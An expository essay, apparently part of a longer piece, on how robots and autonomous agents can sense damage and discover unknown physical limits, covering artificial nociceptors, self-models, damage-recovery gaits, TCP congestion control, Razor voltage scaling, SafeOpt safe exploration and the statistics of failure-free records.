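Homeostatic reinforcement learning takes the set point as given, which Keramati and Gutkin list as a limitation of their theory. Some biologists think the body adjusts its set points in advance of a demand, and call this allostasis. Similarly, a robot might normally keep its battery at 60% to slow ageing and raise the target to 95% before a long trip. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) uses the word more loosely, for any learned behaviour that protects homeostasis in advance. That would include warming up before a dose of ethanol lowers body temperature, which an agent can do with a fixed set point.

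A set point that adapts to experience may move in the wrong direction. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that such a set point could explain drug tolerance, and through it addiction and obesity. Suppose a robot moves its temperature set point a tenth of the way towards the current temperature every hour. If the set point starts at 60 °C and the motor stays at 80 °C, the set point reaches 73 °C after ten hours. The drive has then fallen from 20 to 7, and the agent could earn a reward for that fall although the motor has not cooled.

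Some theorists doubt that bodies have set points. They argue that a variable such as body weight settles where opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, because one can always write a drive function whose lowest point is the settling point. But a settling point isn't necessarily safe. A motor under a steady load settles at whatever temperature its current and cooling produce, even if that heat damages it.

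Evolution gave animals set points that mostly suit their bodies. Keramati and Gutkin propose that natural selection shaped both the set point and the steepness of the drive, so that an animal's drive is high in states that are rare for its species. Engineers can imitate this with two loops. In the inner loop, each agent learns to satisfy its own set points. In the outer loop, the agents that last longest pass on their set points, with small changes, to the next generation.

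Simulated evolution can produce survival skills without a hand-designed reward for each one. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes work by Aaron Walsman's team, whose agents lived in worlds where food could be far from water. Agents with better sensors reliably evolved the ability to travel long distances between the two. In another simulated ecosystem, creatures updated their own reward functions during their lives, and the population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but eventually harmful.

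Evolution gains this knowledge through the deaths of individuals. To compare 1,000 candidate set points on real hardware, a company might need 1,000 robots, many of which would burn out. A simulation is cheaper, but somebody has to enter the temperature at which the motors fail.

A machine might also get some information from how its own body changes. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) argues that set points are not arbitrary, because they are tied to the body's ability to function. It describes a vulnerable body as one that becomes harder to maintain as its condition worsens. Motors have this property to some extent, because a winding that is 50 °C hotter produces about 20% more heat from the same current. A robot could measure the rise in resistance that causes this, but resistance rises smoothly, so it does not show where the insulation begins to break down.

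## Can a machine sense damage and protect itself from more?

A robot gets little warning before its motor insulation breaks down, but some other kinds of harm are easier to sense. Robots in laboratories can pull back from a needle, detect that a leg is missing, and find a way to walk without it. A robot may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a robotic hand that pulls back from a needle may be unable to tell whether the needle has already cut it, and a six-legged robot that walks well after losing a leg may have had no way to protect that leg.

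The simulator gave the agents in EVAAA their level of damage as a number, but a physical robot has to work out its own damage from its sensors.

### Pulling away from harmful contact

In animals, nerve endings called nociceptors respond only when heat, pressure or a chemical is strong enough to threaten tissue. Their signals can travel through the spinal cord and make a limb withdraw before the brain responds. An artificial nociceptor is a sensor or circuit that doesn't respond to ordinary touch but triggers a protective movement when the stimulus exceeds a certain level. It works like a cutoff, but moves the robot instead of stopping it.

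A protective reflex has to be fast. *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built into a robot finger. A camera films the inside of a soft pad at up to 400 frames per second, and a chip next to the camera turns each frame into a map of how deeply something is pressing in. If the depth at any point exceeds a set threshold, the chip starts the motor directly.

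When the researchers pushed a pin into the pad, the finger began to move after 28.3 milliseconds on average, of which the motor accounted for 18.1. With a GelSight Mini, a tactile sensor that sends its images to a PC, the same motor took 169.9 milliseconds to respond. Human withdrawal reflexes take 65 to 137 milliseconds. A pin moving at 10 cm per second would travel about 3 mm before the finger reacted in the first set-up and 17 mm in the second. The two set-ups had different cameras, so the chip may not account for all of the difference.

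A reflex can also vary in strength. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, covered an industrial robot arm with ten air-filled pads that measure changes in their internal pressure. The arm does not react to changes below 6 hectopascals. Above that, a formula sets the strength of the reflex at about 17% for a change of 9 hectopascals, 67% for 16 and 100% for 20 or more.

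The researchers tried two reflexes that use this formula, one modelled on human withdrawal and one that moves the touched pad straight back. They also tried a third, which makes the same movement wherever someone touches the arm. Most of the 15 people who tested them found this third reflex the safest and most natural, perhaps because it was the most predictable. The researchers did not measure how well each reflex protected the arm.

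*Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć* (Łysoń, 2026) describes how a Chinese team tested protection more directly with an electronic skin called NI-skin. The skin has more than 10,000 measuring points and produces a new map of touch every 10 milliseconds. The system recognises danger from the force, how concentrated it is, and how quickly the pattern changes. A robot hand with this skin loosened its grip on a spiny chestnut and pulled back from a needle before the point went through. When the researchers switched the reflex off, the hand kept moving and the needle damaged some of the sensors.

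Łysoń points out that false alarms could be a problem. If the skin is too sensitive, the robot will interrupt its work whenever it handles something rough.

### When the threshold falls after an injury

A pressure that is harmless for a moment can do damage if it continues. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor built to account for this. One part detects the place and strength of a touch immediately, and another produces a signal that builds up over time.

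The second part contains a layer of graphene that conducts better under pressure. It is wired to a transistor with a film of chitosan, a material usually made from shellfish shells. Pressing on the graphene raises the voltage on the film, and protons in the film gather next to the transistor's channel, which lets more current through. The protons take time to drift back, so a second press soon after the first adds to its remaining effect. When the researchers applied two electrical pulses 39 milliseconds apart, the second response was 57% larger than the first. With 1.1 seconds between the pulses, it was only 4% larger.

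The system treats a current above 3.5 microamperes as a warning of harm. In one test, a pressure of 12.8 kilopascals was enough to raise the current to this level. On a robot hand, 10 kilopascals for 0.21 seconds did not trigger withdrawal, but the same pressure for 0.49 seconds did. After that, the hand withdrew when the pressure had lasted only 0.06 seconds.

This last change imitates sensitisation, in which injured skin becomes so sensitive that a light touch can hurt. The sensitivity protects the wound from further harm while it heals. Few devices adjust their own limits this way. Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Self-reconfigurable multifunctional memristive nociceptor for intelligent robotics*, call a self-adjusting threshold one of the most essential features of human nociceptors and note that artificial ones have lacked it.

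The faster withdrawal is a built-in adjustment, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as a form of learning. A strong press makes the device more sensitive whether or not it has damaged anything. In a separate test, the researchers imitated an injury by pressing the sensor at 46 kilopascals, and the sensor then responded more strongly to a light press. If the device were learning where harm begins, its threshold would depend on which pressures had caused damage, and the threshold would rise again if a pressure proved harmless.

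The sensitivity also fades quickly. The response to a light press was higher than normal 1.4 seconds after a strong press but back to normal after 4 seconds. Such brief sensitivity would do little to protect a robot with a real cut, because its skin does not heal.

None of this shows that the machine feels pain. Huaping Wu, the study's senior author, says the device does not feel pain (Öz, *Scientists Built Prosthetic 'Skin' That Mimics One Crucial Feature of Pain*, 2026).

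The team also put the sensors inside the prosthetic sockets of three people with below-the-knee amputations. According to Öz, the warnings correctly identified 86.4% of brief episodes of discomfort and 90.9% of prolonged ones, judged by the wearers' own ratings and by observers. The researchers can check the warning threshold for a socket against the wearer's reports of pain. To check it for a robot hand, they would have to press on the hand until something broke, because it can't report pain.

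### Detecting that something has broken

The simplest damage detector checks whether each part still responds. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes a skin made of replaceable modules. According to TechSpot, each sensor regularly sends a pulse to confirm it is working. If the pulses stop, the system marks that patch as damaged or disconnected. Like a watchdog timer, this check can miss a part that malfunctions but still sends its signal on time.

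Partial damage is harder to detect. In *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin*, Fukagawa and Matsumoto (2026) trained a neural network only on touches to an intact artificial skin, so that it could recognise damage as a departure from normal. The skin is a grid of copper wires under a silicone sheet, with 36 crossing points that sense touch. They recorded 300 sequences of a hand pressing and sliding on it, and the network learned to reproduce each pattern of touch and predict the next one.

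The system reports new damage only if two scores are both above their thresholds. The "pain" score is high when the network reproduces or predicts the current touch badly. The "damage" score measures how far the network's internal summary of the touch has moved from its normal average, with some weight on how much it varies over time.

The researchers then cut the skin with a utility knife. Under light touch, the system gave no false alarms, but it often missed the damage. Its overall area under the curve (AUC) was 0.653, which means that a random reading from damaged skin got a higher score than a random reading from intact skin about 65% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a simple threshold on the raw signal achieved 51%.

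Strong touch caused more false alarms. When the researchers pressed hard on intact skin, the system reported damage in 72 of 340 frames (21%), yet according to the paper's abstract there were no false alarms under strong contact.

This skin also has a form of sensitisation. Each time the system registers pain, a number that lowers the pain threshold moves halfway from its current value to its maximum of 0.1. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.0875 after three such steps. Without pain, it moves only 0.5% of the way towards −0.1 at each step, so it takes about 138 steps to return from 0.1 to zero. Fukagawa and Matsumoto chose these values, which apply equally to a cut and a hard but harmless press.

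### Self-models

Damage to a leg or a motor changes how the whole robot moves. A robot can detect this change if it has a self-model, which predicts what its sensors should read after a movement. A large difference between the prediction and the reading suggests that the body has changed, although slippery ground might also cause such a difference.

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out a model of its own structure from its motor commands and sensor readings. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) explains what happens when the model doesn't match the readings. The robot makes a movement and records the result. A program then searches for models of the body that would explain all the results so far, chooses another movement to test them, and repeats the process.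 It then uses the best model to find a new gait. After losing a leg, the robot found a new way to walk.

Testing movements for which the candidate models predict different results saves a great deal of time. Suppose one model has lost its front left leg and another has a stuck joint in that leg. Lifting a back leg might tilt both models in the same way, so trying it on the robot would not show which model is more accurate. Pushing down with the front left leg would give different results, so a single trial could rule out one of the models. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier methods could take hundreds of thousands of movements, and that a planetary rover attempting so many might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

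Later self-models use neural networks. The robot in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) learned from camera images which parts of space its body occupies in each pose. When a motor broke or a link became longer, the model's error rose sharply. The researchers could also identify the type of change by comparing the joint angles given to the model with the angles that best matched the robot's actual shape. After the robot made some more random movements, the model took about eight minutes to update.

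Random movements are risky for a robot that has just lost a leg. The method in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids them by using motion-sensor readings from the damaged robot as it tries to walk normally. A program simulates the same gait with different legs missing or faulty and looks for the closest match to those readings. A six-legged robot has 2⁶ = 64 possible configurations even if each leg can only be present or missing.

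Some systems rely on someone else to diagnose damage. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) gives the robot's motion model a written description of the damage, which the model uses to adjust its predictions.

### Predicting wear

Wear happens gradually, so a machine may be able to predict a failure long before it occurs. Engineers call the time left before failure the remaining useful life. They usually estimate it by training a model on records from similar parts that have already worn out.

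In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019), Severson, Attia and colleagues repeatedly charged and discharged 124 lithium-ion cells until each had lost a fifth of its nominal capacity, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Their best model used data from a cell's first 100 cycles to predict how many cycles it would last in total, with an average error of 9.1%.

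After 100 cycles, most of the cells had not yet lost noticeable capacity, but the relation between voltage and charge during discharge had already changed slightly, and more so in the cells that would fail early. The model could use this precursor because the researchers had worn out other cells of the same type. The researchers also chose what counted as the end of life. They followed the common convention of 80% of nominal capacity, although a cell at 79% still works.

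### Finding another way to walk

A robot can recover from damage without identifying the broken part. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes self-modelling from control adaptation, in which the robot searches directly for behaviour that still works. Self-modelling can handle very large changes to the body, while control adaptation often assumes that the damaged robot still moves much like the simulated one.

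The best-known example of control adaptation is *Robots that can adapt like animals*, by Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret (2015). They first simulated an undamaged six-legged robot and collected about 13,000 gaits that used the legs in different proportions, together with the speed of each. The real robot then used this collection whenever it was damaged:

1. It tries the most promising gait and measures its speed.
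2. If the gait is slower than expected, the program lowers its predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
3. It chooses the next gait from the updated predictions, balancing high speed against uncertainty.
4. It stops when the best gait so far is at least 90% as fast as the best it still expects to find.

For example, if a gait that relies on the front left leg fails, the program lowers its performance estimates for other gaits that rely on that leg and tries ones that hardly use it. In tests with different kinds of leg damage, the robot usually found a good gait in less than two minutes. The T-Resilience algorithm, which Cully and Mouret had helped develop two years earlier, took about 20 minutes and 25 trials.

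Some newer robots adapt to damage without trials. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes robots built from self-contained legs that can each move independently. The researchers trained a single policy to control damaged bodies, then tested it on kinds of damage it had not been trained on by cutting off more and more modules. The policy adapted as the robot moved, so the robot did not have to stop and search for a new gait.

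These methods restore movement but don't necessarily prevent further damage. The fastest gait on five legs may overload one of them, and a trial may make the robot fall. *Safety-aware robot damage recovery using constrained Bayesian optimization and simulated priors* (2016), by Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, extends the method of Cully and colleagues to predict both the robot's speed in a trial and whether the trial would be unsafe by criteria the researchers set. In simulation, a damaged humanoid crawled faster within the safe range and made fewer unsafe attempts than with the original method.

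A damaged robot may also need to avoid places it could cross before. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) tested this with 100 damaged versions each of the Go2 and the H1, a humanoid. A model from before the damage poorly predicted which hazardous terrain a robot could still cross (AUC of about 0.6). Two carefully chosen test runs gave about as good a ranking as four attempts at every type of hazard, with fewer falls.

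In another test, on 80 Go2 robots with more severe damage, the planner chose an impossible route in fewer than 5% of missions on average, partly because it declined between 45% and 60% of them. Some of the declined missions may have been impossible anyway, but turning down about half of all missions makes a robot considerably less useful.

### Which thresholds did the machines learn?

People set almost all of the thresholds in these systems, as the table shows. In one case, a program calculated the value from data, but people still chose the rule.

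| System | Threshold | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, robot finger | Depth of contact | Set by hand |
| Babayeva and colleagues, robot arm | 6 hectopascals | Set by hand after preliminary trials |
| Qiu and colleagues, robot hand | 3.5 microamperes | Set by hand; its fall after a strong press is built in |
| Fukagawa and Matsumoto, artificial skin | Pain score | Calculated from normal touches, using a percentage set by hand |
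| Severson and colleagues, battery cells | 80% of nominal capacity | Convention |
| Cully and colleagues, six-legged robot | Stop searching at 90% of the best expected speed | Set by hand |

Fukagawa and Matsumoto set their pain threshold at the value that 95% of normal touches stay below, so about one normal touch in twenty will exceed it, even if all the touches are gentle. The threshold separates common touches from unusual ones, not safe touches from harmful ones. A gentle but unfamiliar touch could exceed it, while a familiar touch that slowly wears out the skin would not.

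Qiu and colleagues chose 3.5 microamperes because, from about that level, the current faded gradually after a press instead of disappearing at once. Like the 45° bound in Ashby's homeostat, that level depends on the circuit and does not indicate how much pressure the robot's hand can withstand.

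## Can an agent find an unknown limit by probing?

An agent can find an unknown limit by pushing towards it if it can recover from going too far, or if something measurable changes before the harm happens. Computers on the internet, for example, often exceed the capacity of their connections, which usually causes only a short delay.

### Sending faster until data goes missing

The amount of data an internet route can carry depends on every link along the way and on other people's traffic, so a computer sending a file can't be given the limit in advance. TCP, the protocol that much of the internet uses to deliver data reliably, finds the limit by trial. The sender splits the file into segments, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. The congestion window is the number of segments that may be in transit at once.

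*TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) sets out the standard rules. The sender starts with a window of two to four segments and roughly doubles it on each round trip. When a segment is lost, the sender resends it and halves the window, then adds about one segment per round trip until the next loss. If acknowledgements stop, it cuts the window to one segment.

Suppose a route can carry 20 segments per round trip. A sender that starts with 3 doubles to 6, 12 and then 24, and loses four segments. It halves its window to 12, then adds one segment each round trip until it reaches 21 and loses one. It then drops to 10 and starts climbing again. Each climb from 10 to 21 takes 12 round trips and carries 186 segments, and the sender has to resend only one of them.

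Nobody told the sender that the capacity was 20. Allman and colleagues recommend setting the initial threshold for slowing down as high as possible, so that the network determines the rate rather than an arbitrary figure in the computer. The sender also has to keep probing because the capacity can change. If a neighbour starts a video call and the capacity falls to 15, the next losses will reveal the drop.

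A newer method, CUBIC, also stores the limit it has found. *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks* (Xu, Ha and colleagues) describes the version that Linux, Windows and Apple systems use by default. After a loss, CUBIC records the window size when the loss occurred and cuts the window to 70% of that size. The window grows quickly at first, levels off near the recorded size, and grows quickly again only when it is well past that size.

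CUBIC cuts a window of 1,000 segments to 700. Under its formula, the window grows back above 960 in four and a half seconds, then takes about as long again to cover the last 40 segments. CUBIC therefore approaches the last known limit slowly and spends most of its time close to it. Under the older rule, a sender with a round trip of a tenth of a second would need 50 seconds to climb from 500 segments to 1,000.

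This probing is harmless because the sender keeps a copy of each segment until the receiver acknowledges it. Some routers also give early warning by marking segments when congestion begins, before they have to discard any. A sender that slows down at these marks can stay near the limit with fewer losses.

### Lowering the voltage until errors appear

A processor can find the limit of its own circuits in a similar way. Lowering a chip's supply voltage reduces its energy use, which is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, but also slows its circuits. If the voltage is too low, a signal arrives after the clock tick at which the chip records it, and the chip records the wrong value. Manufacturers usually avoid this by choosing a voltage high enough for their slowest chip under the worst conditions.

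Razor, a processor design from the University of Michigan and the chip company ARM, lowers the voltage until errors appear and then repairs them. *A Self-Tuning DVS Processor Using Delay-Error Detection and Correction* (Das, Roberts and colleagues, 2006) describes the first complete chip of this kind. Wherever a signal might arrive late, the chip has a second storage circuit, called a shadow latch, that records the same signal up to half a clock cycle later. If the two values differ, the first is wrong, so the chip replaces it with the later value and cancels any work that used the wrong one. Only 207 of the chip's 2,801 storage circuits needed a shadow latch, and the additions used less than 3% of its power.

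The researchers tested 33 chips at 120 MHz. The best one made its first errors at 1.46 volts and the worst at 1.76. A manufacturer without Razor would have to run all of them at 2.04 volts, which is the worst chip's 1.76 plus 0.10 for operation at 105 °C and 0.18 for dips in the power supply.

One typical chip drew 160.5 milliwatts at 2.04 volts but only 104.5 at 1.63 volts, where its first errors appeared, in about one in 100 million cycles. Because errors were so rare, the researchers could lower the voltage further, until one cycle in a thousand had an error and the chip drew 89.7 milliwatts. Across all 33 chips, running at that error rate saved about 50% of the energy on average. At higher error rates, the energy used to correct errors soon outweighs the saving.

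A controller holds the error rate near that level by changing the voltage by about 2 millivolts every millisecond. When the test program switched to more demanding instructions, the error rate jumped to about 15% and stayed high until the controller had raised the voltage enough. The voltage averaged 1.59 volts in the easy part of the program and 1.72 in the hard part. The limit therefore depends on the chip, its temperature and the work it is doing, and a voltage fixed at the factory has to be high enough for the worst combination of all three.

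Razor still needs a limit from its designers. If the voltage fell so far that even the shadow latch recorded the wrong value, the chip might not detect the error. Das and colleagues therefore require a minimum voltage, calculated for the worst case, at which the shadow latch is always right.

Razor also probes only the lower voltage limit, where going too far produces a wrong number that the chip can correct. Too high a voltage ages the circuits, as it did in Intel's desktop processors, and a shadow latch can't reverse that.

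### Using a cutoff to make failure recoverable

A robot can sometimes recover from exceeding a limit because a cutoff stops it before it is damaged. A Go2 that shuts down at 86 °C can walk again after it cools, so it could in principle try increasingly heavy loads and note which ones cause a shutdown, as long as it doesn't break anything when it collapses.

Engineers already tune machines through trials that may fail. They often use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that did this on real hardware and distinguishes methods by how many failures they allow. Some allow any number during the search and require only the final settings to be safe. Others allow a fixed number, and the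 strictest allow none.

If an operator or a safety function cuts a trial short, there may be no measurement, only a record that the trial failed. A simple remedy is to record a fixed bad score. Another is to record a pessimistic prediction from the model, which steers later trials away from similar settings.

A robot that learned from its own shutdowns would find out which loads trip the cutoff, but not how much heat its motors can stand.

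### Expanding from a safe starting point

When even one failure is too many, the agent needs a measurement that approaches a limit before anything goes wrong. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method for this. The user must supply at least one setting known to be safe, a safety threshold, and a bound on how fast the measured quantity can change from one setting to another (a Lipschitz constant).

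For a temperature that must stay at or below Tmax, a new setting counts as safe if

T + L × d ≤ Tmax

where T is the temperature at a setting already tested, L is the bound, and d is the distance from that setting to the new one.

Suppose a robot's hottest motor settles at 60 °C when the robot carries 10 kg. The limit is 80 °C, and each extra kilogram adds at most 5 °C. The 20 °C margin therefore allows another 4 kg, so the robot can safely try 14 kg. If the motor settles at 68 °C with that load, the remaining 12 °C allow another 2.4 kg. The table continues the calculation for a motor that actually warms by 2 °C per kilogram.

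| Load tested | Temperature measured | Margin below 80 °C | Next load allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 60 °C | 20 °C | 14 kg |
| 14 kg | 68 °C | 12 °C | 16.4 kg |
| 16.4 kg | 72.8 °C | 7.2 °C | 17.8 kg |
| 17.8 kg | 75.7 °C | 4.3 °C | 18.7 kg |

This robot could carry 20 kg at exactly 80 °C. Each step covers 40% of the remaining distance, so the load approaches 20 kg without passing it. With a more cautious bound of 10 °C per kilogram, each step would cover only 20%, and four steps would bring the load to 15.9 kg.

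Real measurements contain errors, so SafeOpt works with a range for each one and uses the least favourable value. If the reading of 60 °C could be off by 1 °C, the calculation starts from 61 °C and allows 13.8 kg. The calculation also needs the temperature at which the motor settles. A motor with a time constant of 27 minutes takes about 80 minutes to complete 95% of its temperature change, so even a few tests would take most of a working day. A heat model could predict the final temperature sooner, but an error in the model could lead to an unsafe test.

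SafeOpt considers the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe region, and tests whichever has the most uncertain result. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that always tries the most promising setting already known to be safe. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it never tested poor settings at the edge of the safe region, which would have shown that better settings beyond it were also safe.

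Sui and colleagues proved that, if the assumptions hold, SafeOpt will with high probability never test an unsafe setting and will find nearly the best setting it can reach by safe steps. That may not be the best setting overall. For example, if a robot walks steadily at low and high speeds but shakes violently at speeds in between, a search that starts at low speed will never reach the high ones.

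The first tests of SafeOpt used artificial functions, film ratings, and recordings of muscle activity from rats with spinal injuries. For the rat data, the aim was to choose effective electrical stimulation and avoid weak responses. SafeOpt very rarely chose a film rated below the threshold, and the results on the rat data were similar. A method without the safety rule fell below the threshold much sooner.

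### When the bound is wrong

The guarantee no longer holds if the bound is too low. The heat in a motor rises with the square of the current, so each extra kilogram may warm the motor more when the load is already heavy. Suppose the current is proportional to the load, the room is at 20 °C, and the motor settles at 30 °C with 5 kg and at 60 °C with 10 kg. An engineer who uses the slope between these two measurements as the bound gets 6 °C per kilogram. With a limit of 80 °C, the rule allows 13.3 kg, and the motor heats up to 91 °C. The heaviest safe load is about 12.2 kg, where each extra kilogram adds nearly 10 °C.

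A bound that is too high can instead stop exploration early. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) reports that this happened in a simulated pendulum task when the Lipschitz constants were too large.

Choosing the bound is difficult because it describes settings that nobody has tried yet. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes the bound as safety-critical and typically unknown. Some popular versions of SafeOpt leave it out, including the one in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which tunes the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft. These versions use only the statistical model and treat a setting as safe if the model's whole range of likely results there is on the safe side of the threshold.

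That range also depends on other choices, such as how smooth the model expects the results to be. Stenger and colleagues found that most studies set its half-width to two or three standard deviations, although this often invalidates the theoretical guarantee. Under a normal distribution, a setting two standard deviations on the safe side of the threshold has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If a robot made 20 independent trials at such settings, the chance of at least one violation would be about 37%. The review also cites a study in which wrong model settings led to safety violations.

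*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the gap between theory and practice a serious safety issue. It proposes using the statistical model to choose the most useful trial, and only a Lipschitz bound and a maximum measurement error to determine which trials are safe. A poor statistical model then slows the search without making it dangerous. The Lipschitz bound must still be obtained separately, for example from physics or a detailed simulation. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends this method to several safety limits at once and suggests estimating each bound from simulation data or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the result responds to small changes.

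An engineer who has measured a motor's thermal resistance can use the heat equation to calculate how steeply its temperature rises at any current. The engineer in the example could have calculated the 10 °C per kilogram this way, without loading the robot that heavily.

### Recent experiments

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) describes a test on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor-driven arm rotates to balance a rod upright. The program started from a single safe pair of controller settings and ran 20 trials, gradually enlarging the region it classified as safe. The pendulum swung much less around the upright position with the best settings it found than with the original ones.

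*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) describes a longer search, which tuned the controller of a simulated Franka robot arm. The arm had to approach a target fast enough to satisfy a safety rule. The paper reports no violations in 200 trials, even though the best settings lay close to the unsafe ones. But a violation here meant approaching the target too slowly, so the result is better evidence that the method can stay within a threshold than that it can protect hardware.

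These searches adjust a few numbers in a controller, but reinforcement learning has to find a whole policy, so one unsafe action can depend on a long series of earlier ones. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns a model of how the machine responds to its actions. It then draws many versions of the model that fit the data so far and looks for a policy that is safe in all of them. As the data accumulate, the versions become more alike and the agent can act less cautiously. The paper's theorem may require a very large number of versions, but the paper reports that far fewer were enough in practice.

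Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious policy as a fallback. Before each action, the program adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent took that action and then switched to the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may go ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. Both groups tested their methods in simulation and on real robots, and report that the robots explored safely.

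In both methods, however, the limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, not to every moment in it. If a burned-out motor costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that burns out a motor once in ten episodes on average is still within the limit. A smaller budget makes burnouts rarer, but any budget above zero still allows an occasional one.

Poor models remain a problem in newer work. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) tests a ground robot exploring an area where its movements don't always turn out as intended. The robot reached its goal more often than with earlier methods and violated the safety limit far less often. The remaining violations came mainly from poorly chosen settings in the statistical model.

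Vignola and colleagues point out that, without some assumption about how the machine behaves, no policy can count as safe before the agent tries it. Their method assumes that at least one policy is safe under every model the agent considers possible at the start.

### A safe action is not a tolerance

The robot in the load example learns, without being given a weight limit, that it can carry almost 20 kg. But it derives that weight from the 80 °C limit it was given, and it doesn't learn whether the motor would be damaged at 81 °C or only at 120 °C. The network sender and the Razor chip do find the point of failure, because they go past it and repair the result.

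To find the motor's tolerance by the same safe steps, the robot would have to measure the condition of the insulation as well as its temperature. It could, for example, track the small current that leaks through the insulation and raise the temperature gradually while the leakage stayed low. But someone would have to tell the robot how much leakage is too much and how fast it can grow with each degree. The robot would then be relying on a given limit on leakage instead of a given limit on temperature, and engineers would probably have to set that limit by testing other motors until they failed.

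SafeOpt also assumes that a trial doesn't change the machine. Sui and colleagues restrict it to decisions that have no effect on later ones. This suits choosing films better than testing a motor, which may still be hot from the previous test. Waiting lets a robot's motors cool but doesn't undo ageing. Stenger and colleagues describe methods that discard old measurements or give them less weight as a machine changes, and researchers have combined some of these with safe exploration on a quadcopter. These methods keep the estimates up to date but don't account for the wear that the trials cause. Since heat ages insulation at every temperature, a motor could pass an hour-long test at 90 °C with no visible change and still lose part of its working life.

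## What if crossing the limit once is fatal?

If crossing a limit destroys an agent, and nothing measurable changes beforehand, the agent can't learn that limit from its own experience. Its records contain only states it survived. A robot whose motor has survived 90 °C has the same evidence whether the insulation fails at 91 °C or at 140 °C.

Any estimate of the risk at higher temperatures therefore depends on what the robot assumed at the start. Suppose its designer has it assume that the motor fails somewhere between 60 and 140 °C, with every temperature equally likely. Once the motor has survived 90 °C, the failure point must lie in the remaining 50 degrees, so the next degree carries a 2% risk. At 130 °C ten degrees remain, and the next one carries a 10% risk. The chance of getting from 90 to 130 °C without a failure is 20%. With a different starting assumption, the risk of each further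 degree could fall instead of rising, and the robot's record of safe operation can't show which assumption is right.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Sometimes a failure is partly a matter of chance. Suppose each steep climb has a small probability p of burning out a motor, and the climbs are independent of one another. The chance of n climbs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with medical trials, gives the exact solution:

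upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this upper bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten safe climbs give an upper bound of 26%, and 300 give 1%. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the robot needs about 30,000 climbs without a failure. At ten minutes each, that is almost seven months of continuous climbing.

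The robot also has to survive the test. If the true risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 per climb, it has only a 5% chance of completing all 30,000 climbs. Even if the true risk is a tenth of that, a motor burns out before the end about 26% of the time.

Drug companies face the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the drug may still cause them, and that 3/n can make a side effect look more common than it is. This is because 3/n is the highest risk compatible with the record, not a best guess.

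*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2016 calculation by RAND, an American research organisation. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

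*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 contribution to an engineers' mailing list, objects that nobody develops a car without taking many precautions first, so test miles should add to the confidence those precautions already justify. Likewise, a robot's hundred safe climbs mean more if the manufacturer has already tested motors of the same type, but most of the evidence then comes from the manufacturer.

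The rule of three also assumes that the risk stays the same. Results from climbs at 80 °C don't apply at 90 °C, and a motor that ages during the test may be more likely to fail afterwards.

### Why trying everything ends in destruction

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version of the problem, called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no information about which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent's first choice permanently determines its reward.

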